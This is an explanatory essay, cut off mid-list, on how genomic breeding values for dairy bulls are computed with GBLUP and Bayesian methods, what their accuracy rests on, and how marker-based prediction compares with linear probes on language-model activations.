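# Genomic breeding values and linear probes: prediction without knowledge of mechanism

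## What is a genomic breeding value, and what does it leave unexplained?

A genomic estimated breeding value (GEBV) is a prediction, made from an animal's DNA, of the genetic merit the animal will pass on to its offspring for a trait such as milk yield, health or fertility. Dairy farmers in many countries now use GEBVs to choose bulls. The prediction is a sum of small contributions from tens of thousands of positions in the DNA. For almost all of these positions, nobody knows what they do in the animal's body, or whether they do anything. Researchers who study AI language models fit similar predictors, called linear probes, to the numbers those models compute internally. Both kinds of predictor can work well even when their users have little idea why.

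### A bull with no milk record

Badger-Bluff Fanny Freddie, a Holstein bull born in 2004, had no milk-producing daughters in January 2009, when the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ranked him the best Holstein bull in the country based on his pedigree and more than 50,000 DNA markers. Three years later, when he had 346 daughters giving milk, he also led the ranking of bulls judged by their daughters, as the journalist Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* in 2012. Freddie was four at the time of the prediction because the first commercial chip for reading cattle markers came out in late 2007. Breeders can now sample a calf's DNA at birth.

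One bull is weak evidence, and Freddie got his magazine article because the forecast held. According to Madrigal's report on the first bulls bred on their DNA profiles alone, the genomic estimates were slightly too high but still more accurate than the traditional ones.

An animal's phenotype is anything one can observe or measure about it, such as its height or milk yield. A bull has no phenotype for milk, and Weigel, VanRaden and colleagues point out in *A 100-Year Review* that nearly every trait dairy farmers want shows only in one sex. Breeders therefore have to predict a bull's value from his relatives. For decades they did this by progeny testing. They inseminated a group of cows with a young bull's semen, waited for around fifty daughters to grow up and calve, and recorded the daughters' milk yield. By then the bull was four or five years old.

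Breeders waited all that time to learn the bull's breeding value, the part of his genetic merit that he passes on additively. *Application of Genomics Tools to Animal Breeding* defines it as the sum of the additive effects of all the places in the genome that contribute to the trait, expressed as a deviation from the population average. An additive effect is what one version of a gene contributes on average, whatever other gene versions the animal carries. Some of an animal's merit comes from favorable combinations of gene versions, but breeders leave these out of the sum because mating breaks them up.

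A calf gets half its DNA from each parent, so a bull's daughters receive, on average, half his breeding value. American evaluations publish that half as the bull's "predicted transmitting ability". When Freddie led the list, the bull in third place, Ensenada Taboo Planet, had a predicted transmitting ability for milk of +2,323 pounds. *Individual Traits*, from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which calculates the US evaluations, defines this to mean that his mature daughters out of average cows should give 2,323 pounds more than the breed's cows born in a fixed base year. His breeding value for milk is twice that, 4,646 pounds. Freddie's predicted transmitting ability for milk was over 1,100 pounds lower than Planet's, but he ranked higher because the overall index, net merit, also puts a dollar value on fertility and on how long a cow stays in the herd.

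Milk records are noisy evidence about breeding values, and heritability measures how noisy. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, defines it as h² = V_A / V_P, the variance of breeding values divided by the variance of phenotypes. Its main use is in the breeder's equation:

response = h² × selection differential

Suppose milk yield has a heritability of 0.3, and a farmer breeds only from animals that exceed the herd average by 1,000 kg. The next generation should exceed the old average by 300 kg. The other 700 kg came from feed, weather, luck and gene combinations that are not passed on intact. Hill remarks that people widely misunderstand heritability. It describes a population in its circumstances, and it can't be used to work out how much of a particular cow's milk is "genetic". It also varies greatly between traits. It is about 0.8 for human height,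 while Blasco and Toro (2014), in *A short critical history of the application of genomics to animal breeding*, cite selection experiments in rabbits whose results fit a value of only 0.03.

### Markers as signposts

A SNP marker (pronounced "snip") is a single DNA position at which the animals of a population differ, with some carrying an A, say, and others a G. An animal has two copies of each ordinary chromosome, so its genotype at the marker is recorded as 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of one chosen letter. A SNP chip is a small surface covered with known pieces of DNA, which capture the fragments next to each marker. A fluorescent signal then shows which letters the animal carries. Our calf's result is a row of about fifty thousand zeros, ones and twos.

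Causal variants are the DNA differences that themselves change a trait. Breeders call their locations quantitative trait loci, or QTL. The gene DGAT1, which affects the composition of cow's milk, is one of the few well-established examples. Most markers on the chip are not causal, and changing one would not change the trait. They carry information because animals inherit DNA in long stretches, so a marker and a causal variant that are close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. In a given population, animals with a G at the marker may therefore also tend to have the high-milk version of the variant. Geneticists call this statistical association linkage disequilibrium (LD).

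In 2001, the geneticists Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard worked out how to use this across the whole genome, before anyone had a suitable chip. Hayes told the blog Genes to Genomes that the paper "sat in the cupboard" until the technology arrived. Blasco and Toro describe the method as two steps. Breeders first take a training set, which they call a reference population, of animals with both genotypes and trait records, and estimate an effect for every marker. They then take a calf that has only a genotype, multiply each of its marker counts by the estimated effect, and add up the products. GBLUP, short for genomic best linear unbiased prediction, is a standard version that uses the records of animals with similar markers. The method assumes that the markers are dense enough for every causal variant to be in LD with at least one of them, but breeders don't need to know which one.

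Before two full brothers have daughters, a pedigree gives both the same predicted breeding value, the average of their parents' values. But each brother received a different random half of each parent's DNA, and markers can detect these differences, so genomic predictions can differ between the brothers.

### How good the predictions are, and how common

Breeders measure a prediction's accuracy as the correlation between predicted and true breeding values, and its reliability as the square of that correlation. In USDA's *Comparison of December 2008 genomic and traditional evaluations for young bulls*, which covers 7,326 Holstein bulls, average reliability for milk was 38% with traditional methods and 70% with genomic ones, equivalent to accuracies of roughly 0.62 and 0.84. For the pregnancy rate of a bull's daughters, reliability rose from 30% to 59%. Among 123 Jersey bulls, the improvement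 for milk was smaller, from 37% to 57%.

Even a reliability of 70% leaves considerable error. The typical error in a prediction, as a fraction of the spread in true breeding values, is the square root of one minus reliability, which is 0.55 for the genomic prediction and 0.79 for the traditional one. A farmer who relies on one young bull is therefore still taking a risk, which buying semen from several bulls reduces. Nobody ever observes a true breeding value, so accuracy is itself an estimate, which breeders test by waiting to see how the bulls' daughters perform.

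These figures date from the first months of genomic evaluation, which has since become routine. According to CDCB's *National Cooperator Database*, the US database held genotypes from 13 million animals in June 2026, including 1.98 million added during 2025. The animals come from 76 countries, and 88% are Holstein and 93% are female. CDCB's *10M Animal Genotypes in National Cooperator Database* (2024) reports that the first million took seven years to collect. Ireland's cattle breeding federation, ICBF, has just over 6.3 million more in its own database. Among the animals it genotyped in 2025, more were beef-sired than dairy-sired. Farmers also act on the results. CDCB's *The Effect of Genomics* reports that 71% of artificial inseminations in US dairy herds in 2021 used bulls that had no milking daughters.

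The same page credits genomics with doubling genetic progress in US Holsteins: the net merit of marketed bulls rose by $40.33 a year from 2005 to 2010 and by $79.20 a year from 2016 to 2020. It would be a mistake to put all of this down to better prediction. Yearly progress depends on four quantities:

yearly gain = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic spread / generation interval

Much of a GEBV's value comes from having it early. Farmers can use a genomically tested bull at one year of age, whereas they once waited until he was four or five. In the breeding scheme that Blasco and Toro sketch, the generation interval falls from about four years to about two, which would double the yearly genetic gain even if accuracy did not improve.

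### Why breeders felt free to ignore genes

Geneticists have long looked at a genome in two ways. One way is to treat it as a large table, with a row for each animal and a column for each marker, whose entries record which animals share which ancestry. Geneticists can use this table to predict breeding values without assuming anything about what the markers do. The other is to treat the genome as a string of letters, some of which build proteins or switch genes on, and look for the causal variants. Blasco and Toro trace the first approach to Galton, who studied correlations among relatives, and the second to Mendel, who looked for the factors of inheritance. Many geneticists switch easily between the two. The first has so far been more successful in practical breeding, though geneticists using the second sequenced the genomes and made the marker chips possible.

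The American geneticist Jay Lush gave the argument for the table in 1949, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He wrote that breeders could rarely identify the genes behind a trait, but that this was hardly a handicap. A breeder who knew every gene in full detail would, he argued, act much like one who knew only how heritable the trait was and how far its variation came from interactions between gene versions. To choose which animals become parents, a breeder needs only the total effect of their genes. Two bulls with equal breeding values are equally good choices even if entirely different genes produce those values. Lush was thinking of people who select and mate animals, and his argument would be much weaker for someone able to rewrite a single gene.

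Breeders also predicted without knowing the mechanism out of necessity, because the causal variants were hard to find. Geneticists had searched hard for them since the 1990s. By 2014, Blasco and Toro note, they had reported more than 9,000 QTL in pigs but firmly established fewer than a dozen of the mutations responsible. A typical QTL was a stretch of chromosome containing perhaps 200 to 400 genes. In humans, Hill reports that almost 50 loci found in early studies of height explained only about 5% of its genetic variation.

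Critics could fairly object that the breeders' models rest on false assumptions. The infinitesimal model, which underlies much of the theory, assumes infinitely many unlinked genes, each with an infinitesimally small effect. Hill calls this biologically unrealistic but defends the model because the methods work. He cites the long rise in US milk yields, which agrees with the model's predictions. In his own group's mouse experiments, the fit was poor for feed intake in one line but excellent for body fatness in another, even after a fourfold change. I think his most telling example is a comparison with long-term selection experiments, in which models with realistic gene effects, some of them large, fitted the data well and the infinitesimal model fitted almost as well.

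Given that result, breeders can evidently manage with incorrect assumptions about the genes. But biologists have reason to be cautious, because a good fit did little to show which assumptions were correct.

The historians James Lowe and Ann Bruce, who studied pig genetics, describe markers as "ontologically inert", according to *New publication*, the TRANSGENE research project's announcement of their 2019 paper. This means that a marker need not have any structural or functional effect. They also call markers "internally heterogeneous", since physically different kinds of DNA difference can serve as markers, and "relational", since a marker is useful because of its associations with other markers and with the trait. The paper's title, *Genetics without genes?*, comes from a remark by Michael Goddard, one of the three inventors of the 2001 method: "One of my colleagues complained I was a geneticist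 who didn't study genes".

For some inherited defects that kill embryos or calves, breeders do track the individual variant, or the stretch of DNA that carries it, to avoid mating two carriers. Since 2024, the list of 69,200 items used for US predictions has also included some gene tests and QTL alongside the ordinary markers.

### What a mechanism would add

Here, a mechanism means the causal parts and steps that produce an outcome, known well enough to predict what an intervention on them would change. Finding a causal variant is only a start towards understanding a mechanism. Hill gives the example of cystic fibrosis, where doctors know the genetic fault but still find it difficult to turn that knowledge into a cure.

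The GEBV predicts how much milk the calf's daughters will give, but it doesn't explain how their bodies will make it. It also doesn't identify what a gene editor should change, since altering a marker that merely sits near a causal variant should leave the milk unchanged. And it gives little warning of when it will fail. In a breed where the marker and the variant were no longer inherited together, the same sum would still produce a number, even though the marker no longer indicated the variant. Breeders were similarly surprised to find that decades of selection for milk had lowered fertility. They could respond without knowing the mechanism, by recording pregnancies and adding them to the index, but only after they had seen the damage.

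A language model is a neural network that processes text through many layers of arithmetic, and its activations are the numbers it computes along the way. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those activations, fitted to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true. To build one, a researcher runs the model on a training set of texts with known labels, records the activations, and finds the weights that best separate true statements from false ones. In the comparison with genomic breeding values, activations correspond to markers, texts to animals, and labels to milk records.

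Dairy breeders can judge how much to trust a genomic prediction without knowing why it works, because a few years later thousands of daughters show whether the bulls were ranked well. It is less clear whether someone using a linear probe has a comparable test. The analogy between the two predictors may also fail for a more basic reason. Most genetic markers do nothing in the cell, whereas a network uses its activations to compute its output.

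## How does GBLUP turn thousands of markers into one prediction?

The hard part of scoring a calf is estimating the marker effects, because a chip has far more markers than breeders have animals with good records. To test programs that USDA was about to run on real bulls, VanRaden (2008), in *Efficient methods to compute genomic predictions*, simulated 50,000 markers but had only 2,175 older bulls to train on. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line to data, fails here because infinitely many sets of 50,000 effects reproduce 2,175 records exactly, and it offers no way to choose among them.

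Users of GBLUP get a single prediction by making a crude assumption about how large marker effects tend to be. Breeders can calculate that prediction in two ways, which give the same number. They can estimate an effect for every marker and add up the effects of the markers a calf carries. Or they can skip the marker effects and combine the records of other animals, giving more weight to those whose DNA resembles the calf's.

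### The marker model

The model fits on one line:

y = 1μ + Zβ + e

Here y is the column of records, one for each training animal. A bull's record is the average performance of his daughters, corrected for influences such as their herds. The mean is μ, and 1 is a column of ones that gives every animal the same mean. Z has a row for each animal and a column for each marker. Each entry is the animal's count of the chosen letter (0, 1 or 2) minus the population average for that marker, so a positive entry means the animal has more copies than average. The column β contains the unknown marker effects, and e contains everything the markers don't account for, including feed, weather and luck.

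GBLUP treats the marker effects in β as independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and the same variance, σ_β², for every marker. The errors in e also follow a normal distribution, with variance σ_e². Marker effects can still differ in size, but under these assumptions a breeder who hasn't seen the records has no reason to expect more from one marker than from another, and expects very large effects to be rare.

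Under these assumptions, the best estimates are the effects that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared effects, where λ = σ_e² / σ_β²

The first term is small when the effects fit the records well, and the second is small when the effects are close to zero. A large λ therefore means that only strong evidence can move an effect far from zero. Statisticians call this method ridge regression, and *Genomic prediction based on data from three layer lines*, a study of laying hens, sets out genomic prediction in the same form. The solution is

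β̂ = (Z′Z + λI)⁻¹ Z′(y − μ)

where the prime turns rows into columns and I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares, and the inverse does not exist when markers outnumber animals. Any positive λ makes it exist.

### Shrinkage

Pulling estimates towards zero is called shrinkage, and breeders did it long before they had marker chips. Goddard, Wray and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating Effects and Making Predictions from Genome-Wide Marker Data*, explain it with families of cows that share a father. If n daughters of a bull exceed the mean by ȳ on average, the best forecast for his next daughter is

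n × ȳ / (n + λ)

where λ is now the error variance divided by the variance between fathers. Suppose λ is 10. A bull whose ten daughters average 500 kg above the mean gets a forecast of 250 kg, because ten good daughters could easily be luck. If ninety daughters had the same average, the forecast would be 450 kg.

For markers, λ is very large. VanRaden gives it as the sum of 2p(1 − p) over all markers, where p is the frequency of the counted letter, times the ratio of error variance to genetic variance. With 50,000 markers at p = 0.5, and one record per animal for a trait with a heritability of 0.3, λ is about 58,000. If a breeder fitted a single marker with that λ to 2,000 animals, the marker's estimated effect would be less than 2% of the least-squares estimate. The predictions still vary a good deal from animal to animal, because animals inherit long stretches of DNA and thousands of tiny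 effects can add up in the same direction.

The case for shrinking so heavily is that the largest of many noisy estimates are usually too large, which geneticists call the winner's curse. Goddard and colleagues demonstrate this by simulating 100,000 marker effects and adding errors with the same variance as the effects. For the markers with the largest estimates, least squares overstated the effects, but dividing the estimates by 1 + λ, which is 2 here, made them match the true effects on average. This held for every threshold they used to pick the markers.

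The "unbiased" in GBLUP's name means that, if the method's assumptions hold, all the bulls with a predicted value of 400 kg have true values that average 400 kg. In the textbook sense, an estimate is unbiased if repeated experiments on one marker, or one bull, would average out at its true value. GBLUP is biased in that sense because it pulls every estimate towards zero by design. The quantitative geneticist Gianola (2021), in *Opinionated Views on Genome-Assisted Inference and Prediction During a Pandemic*, illustrates this with a bull called Charlie. An owner who wants to know Charlie's own breeding value gets a biased estimate, but a breeder choosing among hundreds of bulls has more use for predictions that are right on average for the bulls at the top of the list.

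### Three markers and two bulls

A very small example shows what the method does to individual markers. Suppose both letters at each marker are equally common, so that subtracting the average count of 1 turns 0, 1 and 2 into −1, 0 and 1. There are two training bulls:

- Bull A has the marker codes (1, 1, 1) and a record 3 units above the mean.
- Bull B has the marker codes (−1, −1, 1) and a record 3 units below the mean.

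With λ = 1, the estimated effects are 1.2 for marker 1, 1.2 for marker 2 and 0 for marker 3. Both bulls have the same code at marker 3, so it can't explain why their records differ. Markers 1 and 2 differ between the bulls in the same way, so their estimated effects are equal. The fitted value for A is 1.2 + 1.2 + 0 = 2.4, which leaves 0.6 of his record as error.

Now a young bull, C, arrives with the codes (1, 1, −1) and no record. His score is

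1 × 1.2 + 1 × 1.2 + (−1) × 0 = 2.4

A larger λ would make this score smaller. With λ = 4, the effects of markers 1 and 2 fall to 0.75 each, and C's score falls to 1.5.

Ridge regression splits the effect equally between markers 1 and 2 because it penalizes squared effects. Effects of 2.4 and 0 would fit both records just as well as 1.2 and 1.2, but their squares add up to 5.76 instead of 2.88. The same equal split occurs whenever markers have identical genotypes in every training animal.

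Suppose marker 2 is a causal variant and marker 1 has no effect. Bulls A and B would still have the same codes and records, so both estimated effects would still be 1.2, and we could not tell from the fit which marker was causal. This doesn't matter for C, who has the same code at both markers, but it would matter for a bull D with the codes (1, −1, 1). His score is 0 because the two effects cancel. But his true value would be −3 if marker 2 alone were responsible for the whole difference between A and B, and +3 if marker 1 alone were responsible.

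Bull D has a combination of letters that neither training bull carried. Gianola warns about the same situation, using the example of a training set that is half AABB animals and half aabb. If the method then scores AaBb animals, it is extrapolating, even if each letter is as common among the new animals as among the old ones.

### The same score from similar animals

The second way to calculate C's score starts with how similar he is to each bull that has a record. We measure similarity by multiplying the two bulls' codes marker by marker and adding up the products. For C and A this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For C and B it gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so C is very unlike B.

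Each training bull also gets a weight based on his record. In this example the weights are 0.6 for A and −0.6 for B. C's score is then

1 × 0.6 + (−3) × (−0.6) = 2.4

Most of C's score comes from B. C differs from B at every marker, so B's poor record raises C's score.

The two routes agree for any number of markers and animals. To see why, multiply out the brackets on each side of this equation:

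(Z′Z + λI) Z′ = Z′ (ZZ′ + λI)

Both sides equal Z′ZZ′ + λZ′. Multiplying both sides by the two inverses gives

(Z′Z + λI)⁻¹ Z′ = Z′ (ZZ′ + λI)⁻¹

and so the ridge estimates are also

β̂ = Z′ (ZZ′ + λI)⁻¹ (y − μ)

Z′Z has a row and column for every marker, while ZZ′ has a row and column for every animal, and its entries are the similarities between animals. In the example, each bull has a similarity of 3 with himself, and A and B have a similarity of −1. Adding λ = 1 to the diagonal makes each diagonal entry 4, and solving the two equations 4a − b = 3 and −a + 4b = −3 gives the weights a = 0.6 and b = −0.6.

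A candidate with marker codes z_c has the score z_c β̂. Writing w for the column of weights (ZZ′ + λI)⁻¹ (y − μ), this becomes

score = sum over training animals of (similarity to the candidate) × (weight w)

Each animal's weight is the difference between its record and its fitted value, divided by λ. A had a record of 3 and a fitted value of 2.4, so its weight is 0.6. All the weights are solved together, so ten nearly identical bulls don't get ten times the influence of one.

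Breeders normally rescale the similarities. VanRaden divides ZZ′ by the sum of 2p(1 − p) over all markers, and the result is the genomic relationship matrix:

G = ZZ′ / Σ2p(1 − p)

The division puts G on the same scale as the relationships breeders used to calculate from pedigrees. Pedigrees give full siblings a relationship of 0.5, but the proportion of DNA they actually share varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and G captures this variation. Each animal's diagonal entry in G, minus 1, measures how inbred it is. Subtracting the average counts also gives more weight to shared rare letters. At a marker where 10% of the population's copies are the counted letter, the average count is 0.2. Two animals with two copies each add 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 to their similarity, while two animals with no copies add 0.04.

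With G in place, the prediction becomes

score = G_c (G + (σ_e² / σ_a²) I)⁻¹ (y − μ)

where G_c holds the candidate's relationships to the training animals and σ_a² is the total genetic variance. This is GBLUP in its usual form. If breeders replace G with the relationships from the pedigree, they get plain BLUP, which the American animal breeder Charles Henderson devised decades before there were chips. According to *Kernel-based whole-genome prediction of complex traits*, Henderson was also the first to show the link between the two routes, and later researchers rediscovered it.

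*On the use of GBLUP and its extension for GWAS* recovers all the marker effects from the animals' scores with a single matrix multiplication. So although the marker form assigns effects to places in the genome, those effects add no evidence about the trait to what the similarity calculation already has.

VanRaden ran both calculations on his simulated Holsteins, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.997. They differed slightly because he calculated the marker effects by repeated approximation and stopped after 1,000 rounds. With smaller data sets and more rounds, the scores agreed perfectly. Calculating the marker effects took 16 hours for one trait. Building G took nine hours and inverting it took twelve minutes, after which similar traits took almost no extra time. This speed advantage shrinks as the number of animals grows, because the inversion time rises with the cube of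 that number.

Many farm animals have records and a pedigree but no genotype. Breeders use an extension called single-step GBLUP for these animals, described in *From linear models to deep learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It merges pedigree and genomic relationships into one matrix, so a cow without a genotype can still contribute her record to a genotyped relative's score. If the two kinds of relationship refer to different base populations, for instance because the pedigree has gaps, the scores may be systematically too spread out or too compressed.

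In all these versions, G is a substitute for the similarity that matters for milk, which is similarity at causal variants that breeders can't observe. *Prediction of Complex Human Traits Using the Genomic Best Linear Unbiased Predictor* states that how well the method separates genetic signal from noise depends completely on how well G describes relationships at those variants.

### Why the marker effects stay unknown

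The problem with markers 1 and 2 gets worse as markers are added. In the example, adding any number to the first effect and subtracting it from the second leaves both bulls' fitted values unchanged, so effects of 3.4 and −1 fit as well as 1.2 and 1.2. In general, if a set of changes v to the effects satisfies Zv = 0, then β and β + v predict the same records for every training animal. With 50,000 markers and 2,175 bulls, there are at least 47,825 independent changes like this.

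Statisticians say in such a case that the records do not identify the effects. Gianola gives the example of a model with 5 million parameters and 500 records, from which one can meaningfully estimate at most 500 distinct combinations of the parameters. A ridge program will still print 5 million effects, because it sets to zero any part of the effects that the records can't determine. This is a consequence of the penalty and isn't evidence about the genome. Gianola notes that each marker then gets only a tiny share of the total. He calls ridge regression a "social democrat" among methods because it makes the estimated effects similar to one another.

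Gianola concludes from this that the linear models of quantitative genetics have little, if any, mechanistic value. He compares a list of estimated effects to the tons of bricks, steel and glass in the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, which would give nobody an idea of the building. His first complaint, that there are too many parameters and too few records, is a mathematical fact. His second is that living things are full of interactions and feedback that a sum of separate effects leaves out, and for that he relies on molecular biology.

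Collecting more records would only partly resolve the first complaint, because the markers are usually not the causal variants. De los Campos, Sorensen and Gianola (2015), in *Genomic Heritability*, work through a case with one causal variant that is missing from the chip and two markers near it. Each marker has a correlation of 0.5 with the variant and 0.5 with the other marker. Even with unlimited records and no shrinkage, each marker is assigned one third of the variant's effect. These two effects are well defined and estimated without error, although neither marker is causal. Together, the markers account for only a third of the genetic variance that the variant causes.

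If the chip did include every causal variant, unlimited records would in principle give each variant its true effect and every other marker an effect of zero. Real samples are far from that limit. De los Campos and colleagues took the genotypes of real people, chose 5,000 positions to be causal, and simulated a trait with a heritability of 0.5. When they fitted GBLUP to 2,500 people using only the causal positions, the estimated heritability averaged 0.498. When they added 300,000 other markers, the average fell to 0.411, even though the causal positions were still included. So the extra markers distorted even a single figure for the whole genome, quite apart from the individual effects. De los Campos and colleagues do not see this as a reason to stop using the models for prediction, and point out that a model can predict well and estimate badly, or the reverse.

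### What other assumptions add

The records alone don't determine the marker effects, so the estimates also depend heavily on the prior assumption about those effects. Breeders have tried many such assumptions. The first two alternatives to BLUP were BayesA and BayesB, and these and the methods developed from them are called the Bayesian alphabet.

In BayesA, every marker has its own variance, drawn from a common distribution. This gives the marker effects a distribution with a higher peak and fatter tails than the normal curve, which suits a trait with many tiny effects and a few large ones. In BayesB, a fixed proportion of the markers have no effect, and the rest behave as in BayesA. BLUP shrinks all equally precise estimates by the same proportion, while BayesA and BayesB shrink small estimates proportionally more than large ones. Gianola describes the result for methods of this type as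 the rich getting richer and the poor getting poorer. Under BayesA and BayesB, a marker with strong evidence keeps most of its effect.

These priors can improve predictions when they resemble the truth, but they can't supply evidence that the records lack. In the earlier example of bulls A and B, a breeder might be sure that only one of the three markers matters. The records would then fit two explanations equally well, one in which marker 1 has the whole effect and one in which marker 2 does. Averaging over both gives the two markers equal effects, as ridge regression did. Any prior that treats the markers alike must give this result. To favour marker 2, the breeder would need outside knowledge, for example that marker 2 changes a protein in the udder.

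Gianola, de los Campos and colleagues (2009), in *Additive Genetic Variability and the Bayesian Alphabet*, raise a sharper objection to BayesA and BayesB. These methods give each marker its own variance, but a marker has only one effect, and a single effect provides very little information about a variance. They measure this information in degrees of freedom. If the prior for a marker's variance has 5 degrees of freedom, the data can raise that to at most 6, even with records on millions of animals. The prior, which they call "totalitarian" in this respect, therefore largely determines how strongly each marker is shrunk, even when users think they are learning this from the data.

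In practice, the objection has mattered less for prediction than for interpretation. *Extension of the bayesian alphabet for genomic selection* (Habier, Fernando and colleagues, 2011) introduced two methods designed to avoid the problem, BayesCπ and BayesDπ, which estimate the proportion of markers without effects instead of fixing it in advance. On real data from North American Holstein bulls, the methods had similar accuracies, and the flaw in BayesA and BayesB had not made their predictions worse.

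Habier and colleagues did learn some biology from BayesCπ. In simulations, its estimated proportion of markers without effects depended on the number of causal variants, but also on the size of the training set. In the Holstein data, the estimates suggested larger individual effects for milk yield and fat yield than for protein yield and the count of somatic cells in milk, which breeders use as a sign of udder infection. *Simultaneous Discovery, Estimation and Prediction Analysis of Complex Traits* reports that BayesR, a related model with four sizes of effect, generally recovered the broad pattern of simulated effects. The researchers still caution against over-interpreting such results, because the true distribution of effects is unknown. Models of this kind may help a geneticist judge whether a trait depends on a few large effects or many small ones, but identifying the variants responsible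 is much harder.

### How much the wrong assumption costs

Researchers can test these assumptions by simulation, because they choose which positions are causal and know every true breeding value. In *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001) simulated a genome with a marker at every centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance, and causal variants between the markers. They had to estimate the effects of about 50,000 haplotypes, which are combinations of letters at neighbouring markers on one chromosome. They then predicted the breeding values of the recorded animals' offspring.

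Least squares could not estimate all the effects at once, so Meuwissen and colleagues kept only the largest. These were overestimates, as the winner's curse implies, and the accuracy was 0.32. BLUP assumed the same variance for every stretch of chromosome and reached 0.73, although they note that this assumption was "far from true" in their simulation. The best Bayesian method reached 0.85, even though its prior was not exactly correct either.

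Dropping the search for the important positions more than doubled the accuracy, and a more realistic assumption about effects added a smaller but still large gain. This second gain was smaller in later work. Goddard and colleagues concede that the 2001 simulation favoured high accuracy, because the simulated population had few effective ancestors, which makes LD strong, and because haplotypes carried more information than single SNP markers do. They add that other methods improved only slightly on BLUP on real milk records.

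VanRaden's simulation was closer to what USDA was about to do. He simulated 50,000 markers that had no effect on any trait and scattered 100 causal variants among them. For young Holsteins, GBLUP's reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.32 for the average of the parents' values. Records on about 20 more daughters would have given a similar improvement. A nonlinear method that shrank small effects more than large ones reached 0.66. For Jerseys, with only 563 older bulls to train on, the reliability was 0.35 with GBLUP and 0.16 with parent averages. The simulation left out selection and any LD among the founding animals, so VanRaden warned that results on real cattle could differ.

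Neither simulation shows what happens when the number of causal variants changes. Clark, Hickey and van der Werf (2011), in *Different models of genetic variation and their effect on genomic evaluation*, varied that number on purpose. They simulated a population loosely modelled on Holsteins, with 1.67 million SNPs, and picked 60,000 of them as markers. The trait always had a heritability of 0.3. Two generations, with 2,000 animals in all, served as the training set, and the task was to predict the breeding values of the 1,000 animals in the next generation. The accuracies that Clark and colleagues obtained were:

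| Positions that affect the trait | BayesB | GBLUP | Pedigree BLUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| All 1.67 million | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 100, all rare | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 1,000, all rare | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

GBLUP's accuracy stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 whether 100 or 10,000 common variants affected the trait, so a breeder could not infer the number of variants from that accuracy alone. BayesB's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57 over the same range. With 100 variants, the ten largest explained 80% of the genetic variance, and BayesB could detect effects of that size. With 10,000, the largest explained only 1%, leaving few effects large enough for BayesB to detect.

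GBLUP's accuracy was less steady when all the causal variants were rare, and fell to 0.46 with 100 such variants, because common markers track rare variants poorly. Clark and colleagues thought this model was unlikely to describe real traits, partly because rare variants easily disappeared by chance over the generations and the results fluctuated widely.

They also simulated a trait that no position in the DNA affected. Each animal's genetic value was the average of its parents' values plus a random deviation. GBLUP still reached an accuracy of 0.40, because markers show which animals are related. Plain BLUP did better, at 0.45, because only the pedigree mattered.

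Clark and colleagues conclude that BayesB is the better method, since it did much better with few variants and about as well with many. They acknowledge helping it by supplying the true genetic variance, although an estimate from the data would have been very similar. The more serious doubt is whether real traits resemble the cases in which BayesB did well. They note that an accuracy of 0.82 is rare for training sets of 2,000 real animals and that 0.5 is more common. In real dairy data, BayesB and GBLUP have almost the same accuracy for most traits, as in the lower rows for common variants. Goddard and colleagues drew the same inference from milk records. They reasoned that if assuming many small effects reduces accuracy so little, there probably are many small effects. This conclusion about the biology of milk comes from comparing two predictors and doesn't identify any genes.

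Putting the causal variants on the chip would not have changed GBLUP's results much, because GBLUP spreads the estimated effects across all markers. When Clark and colleagues gave both methods all 1.67 million SNPs, including the causal ones, BayesB's accuracy with 100 causal variants rose from 0.82 to 0.87, and GBLUP's from 0.56 to 0.58.

Breeding companies have mostly stayed with GBLUP. Gianola sees little scope for routine use of the Bayesian alphabet, and Zhang and colleagues still call linear models such as GBLUP the industry standard in 2026 because they are fast and robust. They report that deep neural networks are often more accurate but take a long time to train and can give unstable results. An improvement that needs less computation is to relax GBLUP's equal-variance assumption by giving markers with larger estimated effects more weight in G and repeating the calculation. In a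 study of nearly 20,000 Hanwoo, a Korean breed of beef cattle, this raised accuracy for carcass traits by up to 8.97%, close to what the slower Bayesian methods achieved.

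## Where does the accuracy come from, and how long does it last?

A genomic prediction can be fairly accurate even if no marker is near a causal variant, as GBLUP's was for the simulated trait that no position in the DNA affected. So an accuracy of 0.6 or 0.7 on real bulls may come from markers tracking the variants behind the trait, or mostly from markers identifying each bull's family. Either is good enough for ranking this year's calves, but information about families fades within a few generations and is almost useless in another breed.

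### Three kinds of information

Habier, Fernando and Garrick (2013), in *Genomic BLUP Decoded*, distinguish three things that markers can capture: linkage disequilibrium, cosegregation and additive-genetic relationships.

They define linkage disequilibrium more narrowly than usual, counting only associations among the founders, the animals at the top of the known pedigree. These associations come from the population's earlier history and apply throughout the breed, so they help predict the breeding value of a calf that has no relatives in the training set.

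Cosegregation lets a marker predict a trait within a family, even when the marker and the gene affecting the trait are not associated among the founders. Suppose a bull has one chromosome with a G next to the high-milk version of a gene, and a matching chromosome with an A next to the low-milk version. Each of his calves inherits long stretches of one or the other, so a G predicts high milk yield among them. Another bull may have a G next to the low-milk version, in which case a G predicts low yield among his calves.

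Additive-genetic relationships, or relatedness for short, don't require the marker and the variant to be close together. If two heifers share rare letters at many markers on chromosome 1, they probably have the same father, which makes them more likely than other pairs to share causal variants on chromosome 20. Here the markers help identify the father, as a good pedigree would. Like a pedigree, relatedness can't rank full siblings, so a breeder choosing between two full brothers needs LD or cosegregation.

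### Markers on the wrong chromosomes

Real cattle have all three kinds of information at once, so Habier and colleagues simulated a population in which they could switch each kind on or off. It had 29 chromosomes, 47,831 markers, 20 causal variants per chromosome and a trait with a heritability of 0.5. The training set contained 1,001 animals from 143 families of half-siblings. They ran the simulation in four versions:

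- **LD only.** Markers and causal variants shared chromosomes and were in LD, but the test animals had no relatives in the training set.
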